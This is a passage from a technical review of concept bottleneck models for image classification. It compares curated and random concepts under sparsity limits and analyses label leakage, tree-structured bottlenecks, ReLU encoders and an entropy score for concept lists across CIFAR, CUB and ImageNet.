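The random baseline replaces the concept layer with an untrained one that has 1,024 random concepts for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 512 for CUB and 4,096 for ImageNet. The table shows ANEC-5 in percent with a CLIP backbone. LF-CBM is the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues.

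| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.55 | 29.52 | 18.04 | 25.37 |
| LF-CBM | 84.05 | 56.52 | 52.88 | 31.35 |
| LaBo | 78.69 | 44.82 | 24.27 | 41.97 |
| Yan and colleagues' search | 53.72 | 14.64 | 3.77 | 3.63 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 65.73 | 59.74 | 60.38 |

Accuracy with the limit distinguishes random from curated concepts far better than accuracy without it. VLG-CBM leads the random layer by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on CUB. LF-CBM and LaBo also beat the random layer on all four datasets, though LF-CBM's lead on CUB is only six points. Srivastava and colleagues used a fixed random seed and reported no error bars, but chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

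Yan and colleagues' search does worse than random concepts, mostly because of how it meets the limit. Its final layer is dense, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts for the whole dataset, and it must separate 200 bird species using five scores. The sparse random model can use a different five for each species from its pool of 512. LaBo's result also needs careful interpretation, because Srivastava and colleagues replaced its final layer with a sparse one.

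Pool size matters for random concepts even at a fixed NEC. Training a sparse layer uses the class labels to select concepts, and this selection works better with a larger pool. A fair comparison should therefore match both the total number of concepts and the NEC.

The advantage of curated concepts also shrinks when each class may use more concepts. The random layer's mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 across the five budgets from 10 to 30, calculated from the reported averages, is about 79%, compared with 67.55% at NEC = 5. Many sparse CBMs operate near the top of that range. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), for example, reports models that use about 25 to 34 concepts per class.

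### Increasing the penalty on random phrases

Wang and Paschke instead tested sparsity by keeping 60 random phrases on CIFAR-10 and increasing the elastic-net penalty, with $\alpha = 0.9$. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over three runs for some of their settings.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.53 ± 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 75.84 ± 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 70.02 ± 1.31 |
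| 0.7 | 56.02 ± 9.35 |
| 0.8 | 37.29 ± 4.73 |
| 0.9 | 38.75 ± 9.42 |

Without a penalty, 60 random phrases reached 89.20% accuracy. The strongest penalty lowers accuracy by about 50 points. The slight rise at the end is well within the spread between runs, which is much larger under strong penalties, probably because accuracy then depends on whether the random draw includes a few useful phrases.

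The sweep includes only random phrases, so it cannot show on its own that sparsity hurts random concepts more than curated ones. Wang and Paschke's CIFAR-10 results for curated concepts from ConceptNet allow a rough comparison. Those concepts reached 91.36% accuracy without a penalty, 85.85% at NEC = 5 and 84.41% at NEC = 3. At the penalty strength used for NEC = 5, which was 0.8, the random phrases reached only 37.29%.

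The 49-point gap probably overstates the difference at equal sparsity. Wang and Paschke do not report the NEC of the random models in the sweep. The same penalty may have left those models with only one or two concepts per class, since it removes weakly informative concepts first. The balance $\alpha$ also differed slightly, at 0.99 for the curated concepts. Srivastava and colleagues match the NEC and find a gap of 16.5 points between LF-CBM and random concepts on CIFAR-10.

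### A backbone that already knows the species

The results above all come from CLIP backbones. When Srivastava and colleagues used a ResNet-18 backbone for CUB, the random layer reached 68.91% at NEC = 5. VLG-CBM reached 75.79%, but LF-CBM, which also uses curated concepts, reached only 53.51%, about 15 points below the random layer. LF-CBM still trailed the random layer when the limit was loosened, averaging 69.11% over the six NEC values against 73.44%.

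The likely reason is that this ResNet-18 had already learned to classify the same 200 species, reaching 76.70% accuracy by itself. Training on class labels tends to move images of the same class closer together in a network's vector space and images of different classes further apart. A random direction in such a space gives similar scores to photographs of one species and different scores to photographs of others.

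In that situation, even one score can separate many classes. Suppose that a random score $s$ is always close to some value $m_y$ for species $y$. The final layer can give the species the weight $2m_y$ and the constant $-m_y^2$, so that its total is

$$\ell_y = 2m_y s - m_y^2 = s^2 - (s-m_y)^2 .$$

The term $s^2$ is the same for every species, so the model predicts the species whose usual value is closest to $s$. With the "has wings" scores from the earlier example, the model would distinguish gulls from sparrows using that concept alone. In principle, it could separate all 200 species with an NEC of 1.

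Real scores vary within a species, and 200 species averages on a single score lie close together, so a real model needs more than one concept. A rough count suggests why five might be enough. Each of the 512 random scores has one species with the highest average and one with the lowest, which gives 1,024 extreme positions for 200 species, or about five per species. If photographs of the same species have similar enough scores, a sparse layer can recognise a species by the few random scores on which it is extreme.

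Two other results fit this explanation. On ImageNet, the random layer's accuracy at NEC = 5 rose from 18.04% with CLIP to 41.49% with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's own classes. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined a ResNet-18 for CUB with almost exactly the same accuracy, 76.67%. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features. An average of fewer than eight active features per photograph retained about 98% of the backbone's accuracy.

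LF-CBM may do worse than random concepts here because its concept layer learns to follow CLIP's scores, and CLIP distinguishes bird species less well than this ResNet-18 does. Following CLIP can discard information about the species that a random projection would keep. LF-CBM also had fewer concepts to choose from, if its list was as short as the 208 concepts that De Santis and colleagues obtained when they built the model for CUB. Its lower accuracy therefore does not show that LF-CBM ignores meaning, since some of the gap could come from making its scores match the concept names.

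Srivastava and colleagues take the low accuracy of random concepts at NEC = 5 as a sign that the limit controls information leakage. This interpretation is reasonable for the CLIP results, but not for CUB with the ResNet-18, where five random concepts per species recover nine tenths of the backbone's accuracy.

### Random names and labels that depend on the class

VLG-CBM beats the random layer with both backbones. The main objection to counting this as passing the test, from De Santis and colleagues, is that VLG-CBM does equally well when random names replace all of its concepts.

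They drew English words of three to eight letters and put "bird" in front to make phrases such as "bird pizza". The prefix made the detector more likely to find a match in a photograph of a bird. Each random phrase replaced one real concept and kept that concept's link to particular species. The rest of the experiment used Srivastava and colleagues' published code unchanged.

De Santis and colleagues measured sparsity with the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), which is based on contributions to a decision instead of weights. The contribution of concept $i$ to class $y$ is the absolute value of its score times its weight, $|s_i W_{yi}|$. For each image and class, they find the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least 95% of the total, and then average these numbers. If five concepts contribute 5.0, 3.0, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the largest three make up 96% of the total,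 so the count is 3, whereas NEC would be 5. With a threshold of 100%, NCC and NEC are equal unless a score is exactly zero.

With random names, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5, so it could recognise a species from one or two meaningless phrases. Real names gave much the same result.

#### How the class gets into the concept labels

The cause is the second stage of VLG-CBM, in which the detector searches each image only for the concepts of that image's class. For example, if "bird pizza" replaces a concept that the language model wrote only for gulls, the detector searches for "bird pizza" only in images of gulls.

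1. In each training photograph of a gull, the detector searches for "bird pizza". It often draws a box around the bird, and the label is then 1.
2. In photographs of other species, the detector never searches for "bird pizza", so the label is 0.
3. The label is now 1 only for gulls. A concept layer that learns to predict it learns to recognise gulls.
4. The final layer gives "bird pizza" a large positive weight for the class "gull" and needs little else.

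In symbols, let $D_j(x)$ be 1 if the detector would find concept $j$ in image $x$, and 0 otherwise. If concept $j$ belongs only to class $c$, its training label is $D_j(x)$ when the image's class is $c$ and 0 when it is not. The best possible prediction of the label from the image is therefore

$$P(\text{label}_j = 1\mid x) = D_j(x)\,P(y=c\mid x).$$

If the detector would find "bird pizza" in almost every bird photograph, $D_j(x)$ is nearly always 1, and the concept score estimates the probability that the bird is a gull. The concept layer is then a species classifier whose outputs are labeled with concept names.

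Real concepts are less extreme. The detector may correctly fail to find "webbed feet" on a swimming gull, so the labels contain some information about what is visible. The language model may also list "webbed feet" for several species, and the concept layer then learns to recognise that group. But the class still affects every label. A limit on the final layer can't remove this leak, because each score already contains class information.

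The leak can even make explanations look better. If the score for "webbed feet" mainly detects gulls, the model's explanations for most gulls will include "webbed feet", and a reader will find that sensible. In a study by Srivastava and colleagues, crowd workers rated VLG-CBM's explanations slightly above LF-CBM's, at 3.33 against 2.67 on a five-point scale. We can't tell from such ratings whether the "webbed feet" score detects webbed feet or gulls.

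In the original results, VLG-CBM's accuracy hardly depended on the number of concepts, which was a hint of the problem. With the ResNet-18, accuracy was 75.79% at NEC = 5 and averaged 75.82% over the six NEC values. With CLIP on CIFAR-10, the figures were 88.55% and 88.63%. A model that combines several partly informative attributes should usually gain more from extra ones.

CUB's majority-vote labels can create a similar leak because they are the same for every photograph of a species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model could score 100% on these labels by recognising the species and looking up its labels, without examining any attribute. These labels match the original labels for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases.

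#### Searching for every concept in every image

De Santis and colleagues fixed the labels by having the detector search for every concept in every image. The label for "bird pizza" is then $D_j(x)$, which doesn't depend on the class label. If the detector finds the phrase in 60% of gull photographs and 60% of all others, the concept no longer helps to identify gulls.

The repair lowered accuracy for both real and random names, and accuracy rose again as the models used more concepts. These are the accuracies on CUB with real concepts, in percent. The last column is the average accuracy over six NCC values from 5 to 30.

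| Model | NCC = 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 58.08 | 71.09 |
| VLG-CBM, repaired | 69.12 | 72.25 |
| M-CBM | 73.70 | 74.18 |
| Original network | 76.67 | 76.67 |

M-CBM, De Santis and colleagues' own model, takes its concepts from the features of the sparse autoencoder. GPT-4.1 names each concept and labels up to about 1,000 images for it.

Part of the loss of about seven points at NCC = 5 may come from noisier labels, so the loss does not measure the leak exactly. Linking concepts to classes had also prevented some labeling mistakes. For example, the detector did not search for webbed feet in images of sparrows, so it could not falsely detect them. The experiment with random names avoids this problem, because "bird pizza" has no correct labels that noise could corrupt.

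After the repair, real concepts give only slightly higher accuracy than random names at low NCC. The repaired model's 69.12% is also almost identical to the 68.91% that Srivastava and colleagues measured for an untrained random layer at NEC = 5. The comparison is approximate because the two limits differ a little, but it still suggests that most of the repaired model's accuracy comes from a backbone that already separates the species.

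The repaired concept layer is also poor at predicting its own labels on new photographs. De Santis and colleagues measured the ROC-AUC, the probability that a photograph labelled as having a concept scores higher than one labelled as lacking it. Guessing gives 50%. The repaired VLG-CBM averaged 62.03%, and its worst tenth of concepts averaged 45.60%. The model still identified 69% of the birds. The detector's labels contain errors, which may partly explain the low scores. M-CBM averaged 90.04% on its own concepts and labels.

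M-CBM was clearly more accurate with real concepts than with random names at NCC values of 3 to 5. From about 10 upwards, the two versions had similar accuracy. So real concepts can have an advantage even with this backbone, but only under a strict limit. De Santis and colleagues add that accuracy with random names remains far above chance in all of these models.

They estimate that the repair, searching for every concept in every ImageNet image, would take about 300 days on one graphics processor, and they did not run it. They tested random names only on CUB with the ResNet-18. Nobody seems to have tested random names in VLG-CBM with a CLIP backbone, so we don't know how much of its 35-point lead over the random layer on CUB comes from the leak. The random layer was untrained, while VLG-CBM's concept layer learned from labels that depend on the class, so random names in the same training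 procedure would be a much better control.

Leakage probably varies between datasets. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), VLG-CBM largely avoids leakage on synthetic shapes but shows 92% leakage on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

### What a small NEC guarantees

A small NEC guarantees that a short explanation covers nearly all of the final layer's calculation. To test this, Srivastava and colleagues set all but the five largest weights for each CUB species to zero. This changed 0.12% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which they had trained at NEC = 5, compared with 49% for LF-CBM and 81% for LaBo, neither of which had an NEC limit. A list of the top five concepts for either of the latter two models would often omit the weights that decided the prediction.

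Limiting how many concepts each class may use also makes it harder to build a good classifier from many weak random scores. How much harder depends on the backbone and on the labels used to train the concept layer. A random baseline with the same backbone, number of concepts and training procedure would show whether the limit has this effect in a particular case.

A model with a small NEC can still use concepts that don't describe anything visible. When Srivastava and colleagues limited LaBo to an NEC of 5, the concept that contributed most to one prediction was "closely related to the goldfinch", which describes a relationship between species, not a visible feature. The concept scores can also be wrong. *Clarity* (2026) compares several kinds of CBM and finds that models can be accurate and sparse while relying on concepts that are wrong for the image.

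A strict limit can also remove concepts that a task needs. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. De Santis and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's pineapple class, which includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field. The class needs enough concepts to cover both, even though a single photograph may need only a few. NCC allows this because it counts the concepts that matter for each image. With M-CBM on skin-lesion photographs in seven classes, 47 concepts had non-zero weights at NCC = 5, compared with 29 at NEC = 5. Accuracy was 72.75% at NCC = 5 and 69.38% at NEC = 5. The higher accuracy could come from covering more varied lesions, from extra leakage, or from both.

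## Experiments that change the architecture

Even with a limit on concepts per class, the final layer can still use any concept from the whole list. Two designs from 2026 change the model to make its accuracy depend more on which concepts it uses. Wang and Paschke replace the single concept layer with a tree of small ones, and Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the network that computes the concept scores. Accuracy with random concepts drops a lot in both designs, but much of the drop seems to have causes other than the concepts' lack of meaning.

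### A tree of small bottlenecks

Wang and Paschke call their design a Concept Flow Model. To build the tree, they average the CLIP image vectors of each class and repeatedly merge the closest classes or groups. They then remove the weakest splits until four branching points, or nodes, remain, and a language model names the groups. Each node has its own concepts and its own small final layer, which only chooses between the branches at that node. If node $v$ has concept vectors $C_v$, weights $W_v$ and a learned number $T_v$ that controls how decisive it is, the probability of taking branch $j$ is

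$$p_{v\to j} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W_v C_v z}{T_v}\right)_j .$$

Suppose the input is a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10. The first node chooses between animals and vehicles, and concepts such as "facial markings" and "fur texture" favour animals. The next node uses "whisker pads" and "pointed ears" to rule out frogs, birds and deer, which leaves a group called "Domesticated". The last node uses "sensory whiskers" to tell the cat from a dog or a horse. If the three branches have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, the path to "cat" has a probability of about 0.85. The model multiplies each class's path probability by a learned constant for that class and predicts the class with the highest result.

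Concepts at the node that separates cars from trucks have no effect on the result for "cat". The isolation is only partial, though, because every prediction uses the concepts at the first node, which can come from any of the ten classes.

The path can also show where a prediction became uncertain. In one of Wang and Paschke's examples, the model misclassified a parking meter as a reel. At the second node, it had assigned 69% to everyday objects and 31% to structures and vehicles.

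### How many random concepts a tree needs

Wang and Paschke's Proposition 4.1 compares how many random concepts the two designs need when a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly in the backbone's $d$-dimensional space. According to the proposition, a flat CBM keeps the classes separable, with high probability, once the number of random concepts is at least some constant times $d$. In a tree with $m$ nodes, each node needs that many of its own, so the whole tree needs about $m$ times as many.

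With $d = 512$, a flat model can copy any linear classifier from 512 independent concept vectors. Each node in a tree makes a different decision and uses only its own concepts, so a tree with four nodes would need 2,048 concept vectors to do the same at every node.

Wang and Paschke do not prove the proposition, and the claim that a node *must* have about $d$ random concepts is too strong. If the images under two branches form tight, well-separated clusters, a single random score can almost always separate them, whatever $d$ is. The factor of $m$ fits their experiments much better. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random dictionary phrases and a four-node tree.

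| Random phrases in total | Flat CBM (%) | Tree (%) | Phrases per node | Flat CBM with only that many phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.02 | 41.90 | 4 | 42.20 |
| 32 | 84.01 | 60.76 | 8 | 56.14 |
| 64 | 89.78 | 75.95 | 16 | 76.86 |
| 128 | 91.26 | 86.30 | 32 | 85.49 |
| 256 | 92.25 | 88.94 | 64 | 89.68 |
| 512 | 92.63 | 90.39 | 128 | 91.04 |

The tree's accuracy is close to that of a flat model with a quarter as many phrases. So replacing semantic concepts with random ones lowers the tree's accuracy in much the same way as it does for a flat model with a shorter list, and most of that loss disappears when the number of phrases is large enough.

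Adding more phrases didn't help. With 512 phrases per node, the tree reached only 90.33%, although each node could then represent any linear classifier. The same tree reached 94.67%, about the same as a linear probe, when its nodes used the image vector directly, so the tree shape doesn't explain the lower accuracy. Training probably fails to find the right weights, as it seemed to in the flat model with 512 phrases.

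Adding nodes lowers accuracy, whereas adding phrases raises it. With 60 random phrases, accuracy fell from 88.41% with one node (essentially a flat model) to 71.86% with four and 54.05% with nine. Deeper trees also lower accuracy with curated concepts, so Wang and Paschke treat the amount of pruning as a setting to tune.

Wang and Paschke also report that the CIFAR-10 tree has an NEC of 6.90, compared with about 57 for the flat models. This looks too low for a tree with 60 concepts. Every node lies above at least two of the ten classes, so each concept is used for at least two classes, and a tree that used all 60 would average at least 12 concepts per class. Either the tree used fewer concepts or they counted them differently. This matters for another of their results, in which the tree beats a flat model with ConceptNet concepts by 90.66% to 85.85% at the same nominal NEC of 5.

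### Where the high SIR comes from

With 60 concepts on CIFAR-10, the tree reached 76.46% with random phrases and 91.59% with curated concepts. Its SIR, the relative gain over random concepts, is therefore 19.78%, about ten times LaBo's. But LaBo's accuracy on the same dataset was 90.93%, so the tree gets hardly any more out of curated concepts than a flat model does. What differs is the random baseline, which was 89.20% for the flat model. Measured against that baseline, the tree's curated accuracy would give

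$$\frac{91.59 - 89.20}{89.20} \times 100\% \approx 2.7\% .$$

The tree's two accuracies differ by 15.1 points, and 12.7 of those come from the tree doing worse than a flat model with random phrases. The last column below, which Wang and Paschke do not report, shows the same calculation for all their datasets.

| Dataset | Tree, random (%) | Tree, curated (%) | Reported SIR (%) | SIR against the flat random model (%) |
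|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.46 | 91.59 | 19.78 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.00 | 72.29 | 16.61 | 5.5 |
| UCF-101 | 72.76 | 84.60 | 16.27 | 6.9 |
| CUB | 47.08 | 65.68 | 39.50 | 25.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 64.89 | 70.79 | 9.09 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | 69.61 | 72.88 | 4.70 | 0.1 |

The recalculated values are within two points of LaBo's SIR on every dataset. Most of the gain remains on CUB, but the flat random baseline is suspiciously weak on that dataset. On ImageNet, the flat random model reached 72.82% with a budget of 1,000 concepts, close to the linear probe's 73.03%, so no curated list could do much better. Even the tree lost only about three points with random phrases, since each of its five nodes had around 200 of them.

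The reported SIR is valid, since SIR compares two concept lists in the same model and Wang and Paschke wanted a design that makes random concepts fail. But it is hard to interpret, because anything that makes random concepts perform worse raises it, including a very short concept list. Yan and colleagues' four-attribute model on CIFAR-10 has an SIR of 93% but an accuracy of only 60%. The tree does better because it keeps its accuracy with curated concepts while the random baseline falls. This is good evidence that a few of the chosen concepts are enough at each node, but it doesn't establish why.

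The SIR is also rather unstable. Wang and Paschke trained four-node trees with 60 random phrases in two experiments, and the average accuracies were 76.46% and 71.86%. Using the lower average would raise the SIR from 20% to 27%.

### Selection or meaning?

Wang and Paschke describe drawing the random phrases from a stored pool and mention no selection step, whereas the curated concepts were selected by logistic regression. The candidates at each node are the phrases that a language model wrote for the classes beneath it. The regression predicts the class labels from the candidates' scores, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and the node keeps the concepts with the largest total weight.

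The earlier rough split of the gain for CIFAR-10 and CUB relies on an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a model at a time. In this one, Wang and Paschke drew concepts at random from the same curated pool instead of selecting them. The table adds UCF-101, where selection matters least.

| Dataset | Dictionary phrases, drawn at random (%) | Curated concepts, drawn at random (%) | Curated concepts, selected with labels (%) | Share of the gain from selection (%) |
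|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.46 | 81.25 | 92.26 | 70 |
| UCF-101 | 72.76 | 81.79 | 85.44 | 29 |
| CUB | 47.08 | 57.54 | 65.79 | 44 |

Without selection, the SIR would be 6.3% on CIFAR-10 (instead of 19.78%), 12.4% on UCF-101 and 22.2% on CUB. So relevant concepts help the tree on all three datasets even when they aren't selected using the class labels, but selection contributes a large part of the reported gain.

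The figures are only roughly comparable, because Wang and Paschke do not give the budget or the number of runs for the ablation, and its results with selected concepts are 0.1 to 0.8 points above those in their main comparison. These differences are small next to an 11-point effect on CIFAR-10. The choice of random baseline matters more, because using the lower average of 71.86% would reduce selection's share on CIFAR-10 from 70% to 54%.

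A larger problem is that the experiment has two factors but tests only three of the four combinations. Nobody has applied the same selection to random phrases, which should benefit from it too. The curated concepts would add about two points of accuracy if selection raised the random tree on CIFAR-10 to 90%, but about twelve if it raised the tree to only 80%.

Some selection methods did worse than choosing concepts at random. Choosing the concepts with the highest average similarity to the images lowered accuracy on CUB from 57.54% to 52.08%, much as it had for Yan and colleagues. Choosing concepts that differ as much as possible from one another raised accuracy on CUB but lowered it on the other two datasets.

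### Does the tree have to make sense?

If the model's accuracy came from meaningful steps, such as first recognising an animal and then a pet, grouping the classes at random should lower it sharply. Wang and Paschke tested this with random trees, where a node might have to separate cats, trucks and frogs from dogs, ships and deer, a split that matches no ordinary concept. Accuracy fell only from 92.26% to 90.82% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.16% to 69.97% on CIFAR-100. It fell more on the other two datasets, by about five points on CUB and by eleven on TinyImageNet.

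On the simpler datasets, curated concepts can support nearly arbitrary decisions almost as well as sensible ones. We would expect this if the node's final layer mostly uses the concepts as useful directions in the image space, but it isn't proof, because a node could also pick out cats, trucks and frogs by adding up the scores for whiskers, wheels and webbed feet.

The explanations are of mixed quality. For a photograph of the weightlifting move "clean and jerk", the last node correctly relied on "weight plates visible on barbell", but the first node's top concepts included "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the cleaning tool concept came from the word "clean" in the class name. The model was still 98.8% confident in the correct answer.

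### The linearity problem

A linear concept layer $W_c$ followed by a linear final layer $W_f$ is equivalent to a single linear classifier, $W_f W_c$, on the backbone's vector $f(x)$. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and conclude that the model can bypass the concepts entirely. Their linear CBM reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 with letter strings as concepts, and also with terms from Roman law.

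The layers merge for any concept list, but not every list is equally good. A short list restricts which classifiers $W_f W_c$ can represent, so the choice of concepts matters a great deal, as the experiments with four or eight concepts showed. Any explanation of the ImageNet100 result has to consider how long the lists were and how the concept layer learned its scores.

Tapli and colleagues used 4,751 concepts from GPT-3 as the relevant list for ImageNet100, and 2,500 letter strings. They do not say how many Roman law terms they used. The backbone was a ResNet-50, which outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers. The target scores came from a separate model, SAIL, which Zhang, Yang and Agrawal (2024) introduced in *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models*. They built it by training small layers that map the outputs of a frozen image model and a frozen language model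 into a shared 1,024-dimensional space.

Let $e(x)$ be SAIL's image vector and let the rows of $T$ be the text vectors of the concepts. The target scores are then $T e(x)$, and standardising them doesn't change the argument. A linear concept layer predicts these scores from $f(x)$. If $B f(x)$ is the least-squares linear prediction of $e(x)$, then $T B f(x)$ is the least-squares linear prediction of $T e(x)$. If the text vectors span all 1,024 dimensions, the final layer can undo $T$ and work with $B f(x)$ directly.

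The concept list then no longer matters. Both lists are longer than 1,024, so a linear CBM should do about equally well with GPT-3's concepts and with letter strings, as long as the strings' text vectors also span the space. The linear CBM isn't quite a linear probe because $B f(x)$ keeps at most 1,024 dimensions of a 2,048-dimensional vector. It reached 87.96% accuracy, compared with 91.30% for the probe.

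### What the ReLU changes

To solve the linearity problem, Tapli and colleagues insert a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The model reached about 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 with relevant concepts, but dropped by roughly 25 points with irrelevant ones. The error bars over ten runs were also much larger with irrelevant concepts, on both ImageNet100 and Places365.

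They argue that the ReLU stops the layers from merging into one and so forces predictions to go through the concepts. Their abstract places it between the concept scores and the classifier. In the method they describe, however, it sits inside the concept encoder, between two linear layers:

$$\hat s = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 f(x)), \qquad \text{class totals} = W_f\,\hat s .$$

The layers on either side of the scores, $W_2$ and $W_f$, are still linear, so they combine into a single linear classifier, $W_f W_2$, on the hidden vector $h = \text{ReLU}(W_1 f(x))$. The original problem remains, with $h$ in place of $f(x)$.

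A small calculation shows that this model could be just as accurate with meaningless concepts. Take the relevant scores $s$ and rotate them, $s' = Qs$, where $Q$ is a matrix that preserves lengths. Each new score is a mixture of thousands of concepts and describes nothing. But an encoder with the same $W_1$ and with $QW_2$ in place of $W_2$ fits the new scores exactly as well as the old encoder fitted the old ones, because

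$$\lVert QW_2h - Qs\rVert^2 = \lVert W_2h - s\rVert^2 .$$

A final layer with weights $W_fQ^\top$ then produces the same class totals as before, and the ReLU doesn't prevent this. Tapli and colleagues penalise the weights' absolute values, which a rotation can change, so in practice the penalty might slightly favour the original scores.

Putting the ReLU after the scores, as in the abstract, would not necessarily remove information either. For any score $s$, $\text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(-s) = s$, so a list that contains each direction and its opposite keeps all the information in the scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that an invertible function such as tanh also removes no information.

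The 25-point drop is real, but a lack of meaning can't fully explain it. Something about these text vectors must make them harder to use. The way the encoder learns could plausibly explain this. A linear encoder with enough capacity can fit each score separately, so adding or removing other scores doesn't affect the fit. With a ReLU, all the scores share the hidden vector $h$, and training shapes $h$ to predict whatever varies most across the list. GPT-3's concepts vary with the kind of object in the picture. Scores for letter strings may vary mostly with things like lighting or background, in which case $h$ would lose information about the classes.

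Unstable training could also explain the lost accuracy. The large error bars suggest that some runs went much worse than others, and Tapli and colleagues kept the same training settings for each dataset. Longer training, a wider hidden layer or a different learning rate might recover some of the accuracy.

The shorter list probably isn't the main cause of the drop in accuracy with letter strings, since 2,500 strings already outnumber the dimensions of SAIL's space. Training the model on 2,500 of GPT-3's concepts would be an easy way to check. Training on rotated scores would be a better control because it would remove the meaning and keep everything else about the list. If accuracy stayed near 85% with rotated scores, the drop with letter strings would have to come from their text vectors.

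Even after the drop, the model classifies about 60% of the images correctly using letter strings, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. In a separate ablation, the ReLU also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts, from 87.96% to 82.27%.

### Judging a concept list before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a measure, called the goodness of concepts, for rating a concept list without training a classifier. They assume that a useful list gives each image a few high scores and many low ones, while an irrelevant list gives it many similar scores.

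For each image, they standardise the concept scores, keep the 100 highest, and turn these into probabilities $p_k$ with a softmax. The result is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{100} p_k \ln p_k ,$$

averaged over all images. Lower is better. With three concepts instead of 100, equal scores would give the maximum, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and scores of 2, 0 and 0 would give 0.67. With 100 concepts the maximum is 4.605. A second version averages the scores within each class before computing the entropy.

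These are the entropies for individual images, with SAIL or CLIP as the scoring model. The relevant concepts came from GPT-3, except on CUB, where they were human-designed attributes.

| Dataset | Scoring model | Relevant | Roman law | Letter strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| CUB | SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| Places365 | SAIL | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
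| ImageNet100 | CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| CUB | CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| Places365 | CLIP | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

The exponential of the entropy can be read as the effective number of concepts that share the probability. With SAIL on ImageNet100, this number is about 39 out of 100 for relevant concepts, 90 for Roman law concepts and 96 for letter strings. The separation is clear on all three datasets.

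With CLIP, the gap in score between relevant and irrelevant concepts mostly disappears. A list of Roman law concepts scores about the same as GPT-3's concepts on ImageNet100 and slightly better than the relevant lists on CUB and Places365. Someone using CLIP's scores to choose a list for classifying birds would therefore pick Roman law over bird attributes. Tapli and colleagues write that the score separates relevant from irrelevant concepts consistently across models, but their figures don't support this for CLIP or for FLAIR, another image–text model. They acknowledge that no single threshold works for every model.

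List length also affects the entropy score, even though only the top 100 concept scores are kept to make lists of different sizes comparable. The top 100 of a short list include many middling scores, so they are more spread out. If the scores were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a list of 370 concepts, the length of CUB's attribute list, would have an entropy of about 4.42, and a list of 2,500, the number of letter strings, would have about 4.51. With CLIP, the gap between these two lists is 0.086, so length alone could account for all of it. Length can't explain the much larger gap on ImageNet100 with SAIL, because the relevant list there is the longer one.

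Tapli and colleagues also tested whether the score can be used to find bad concepts in a mixed list. They combined CUB's attributes with letter strings in a ratio of three to one, then repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that 17.9% of the removed concepts were strings, compared with 13.7% under random removal. But random removal should hit strings about 25% of the time, so these figures are more likely to be the percentages of all strings that each method had removed. If so, using the score removes strings only somewhat more often than random removal does.

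Entropy can also be low when the scores are wrong. It is low whenever a few scores stand out, whether or not the picture shows what their names describe, and shuffling the names within a list wouldn't change the entropy.

### Recovering accuracy by copying a probe

The ReLU lowers accuracy, so Tapli and colleagues compensate with distillation, which trains one model to match the outputs of another. They train the CBM's final layer to match both the class labels and the outputs of a linear probe on the backbone's vector. This raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47% on ImageNet100 and from 33.64% to 35.44% on Places365, where the probe reached 47.33%.

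The probe doesn't use concepts, so distillation trains the final layer to match the probe's outputs using any information in the concept scores that helps. The concept encoder is already trained and its scores don't change, so the extra accuracy must come from fuller use of the information already in them. Some of that information may be unrelated to the concepts' names.

The ReLU model in the comparison between relevant and irrelevant concepts was distilled, so its results with relevant concepts may include some leakage. Tapli and colleagues find that the top concepts of distilled models look highly relevant, but say that these models "need to be further investigated against concept leakage".

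## Tests against known concept labels

Some datasets record which concepts each image contains, so a researcher can measure how well the true concepts predict the class. If a model predicts the class more accurately than any classifier could from the true concepts alone, its concept scores must be leaking information.

### One concept doing the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made this comparison on 36,369 knee x-rays. The task is to predict the severity grade of arthritis from ten clinical ratings. For each rating, they trained models with only that rating in the bottleneck and compared them with a classifier that received the rating's true value. The table gives the root mean square error in the predicted grade, so lower is better.

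| Model | One rating (lowest to highest error) | All ten ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Classifier given the true ratings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model predicts nearly as well with one concept as with ten. With only the tenth rating as its concept, the model has an error of 0.44, while predicting from the true rating alone gives an error of 0.80. The model's score for this concept must therefore contain much more information about the x-ray than the rating it is named after. Joint training makes this more likely because it also adjusts the concept layer to reduce the class error.

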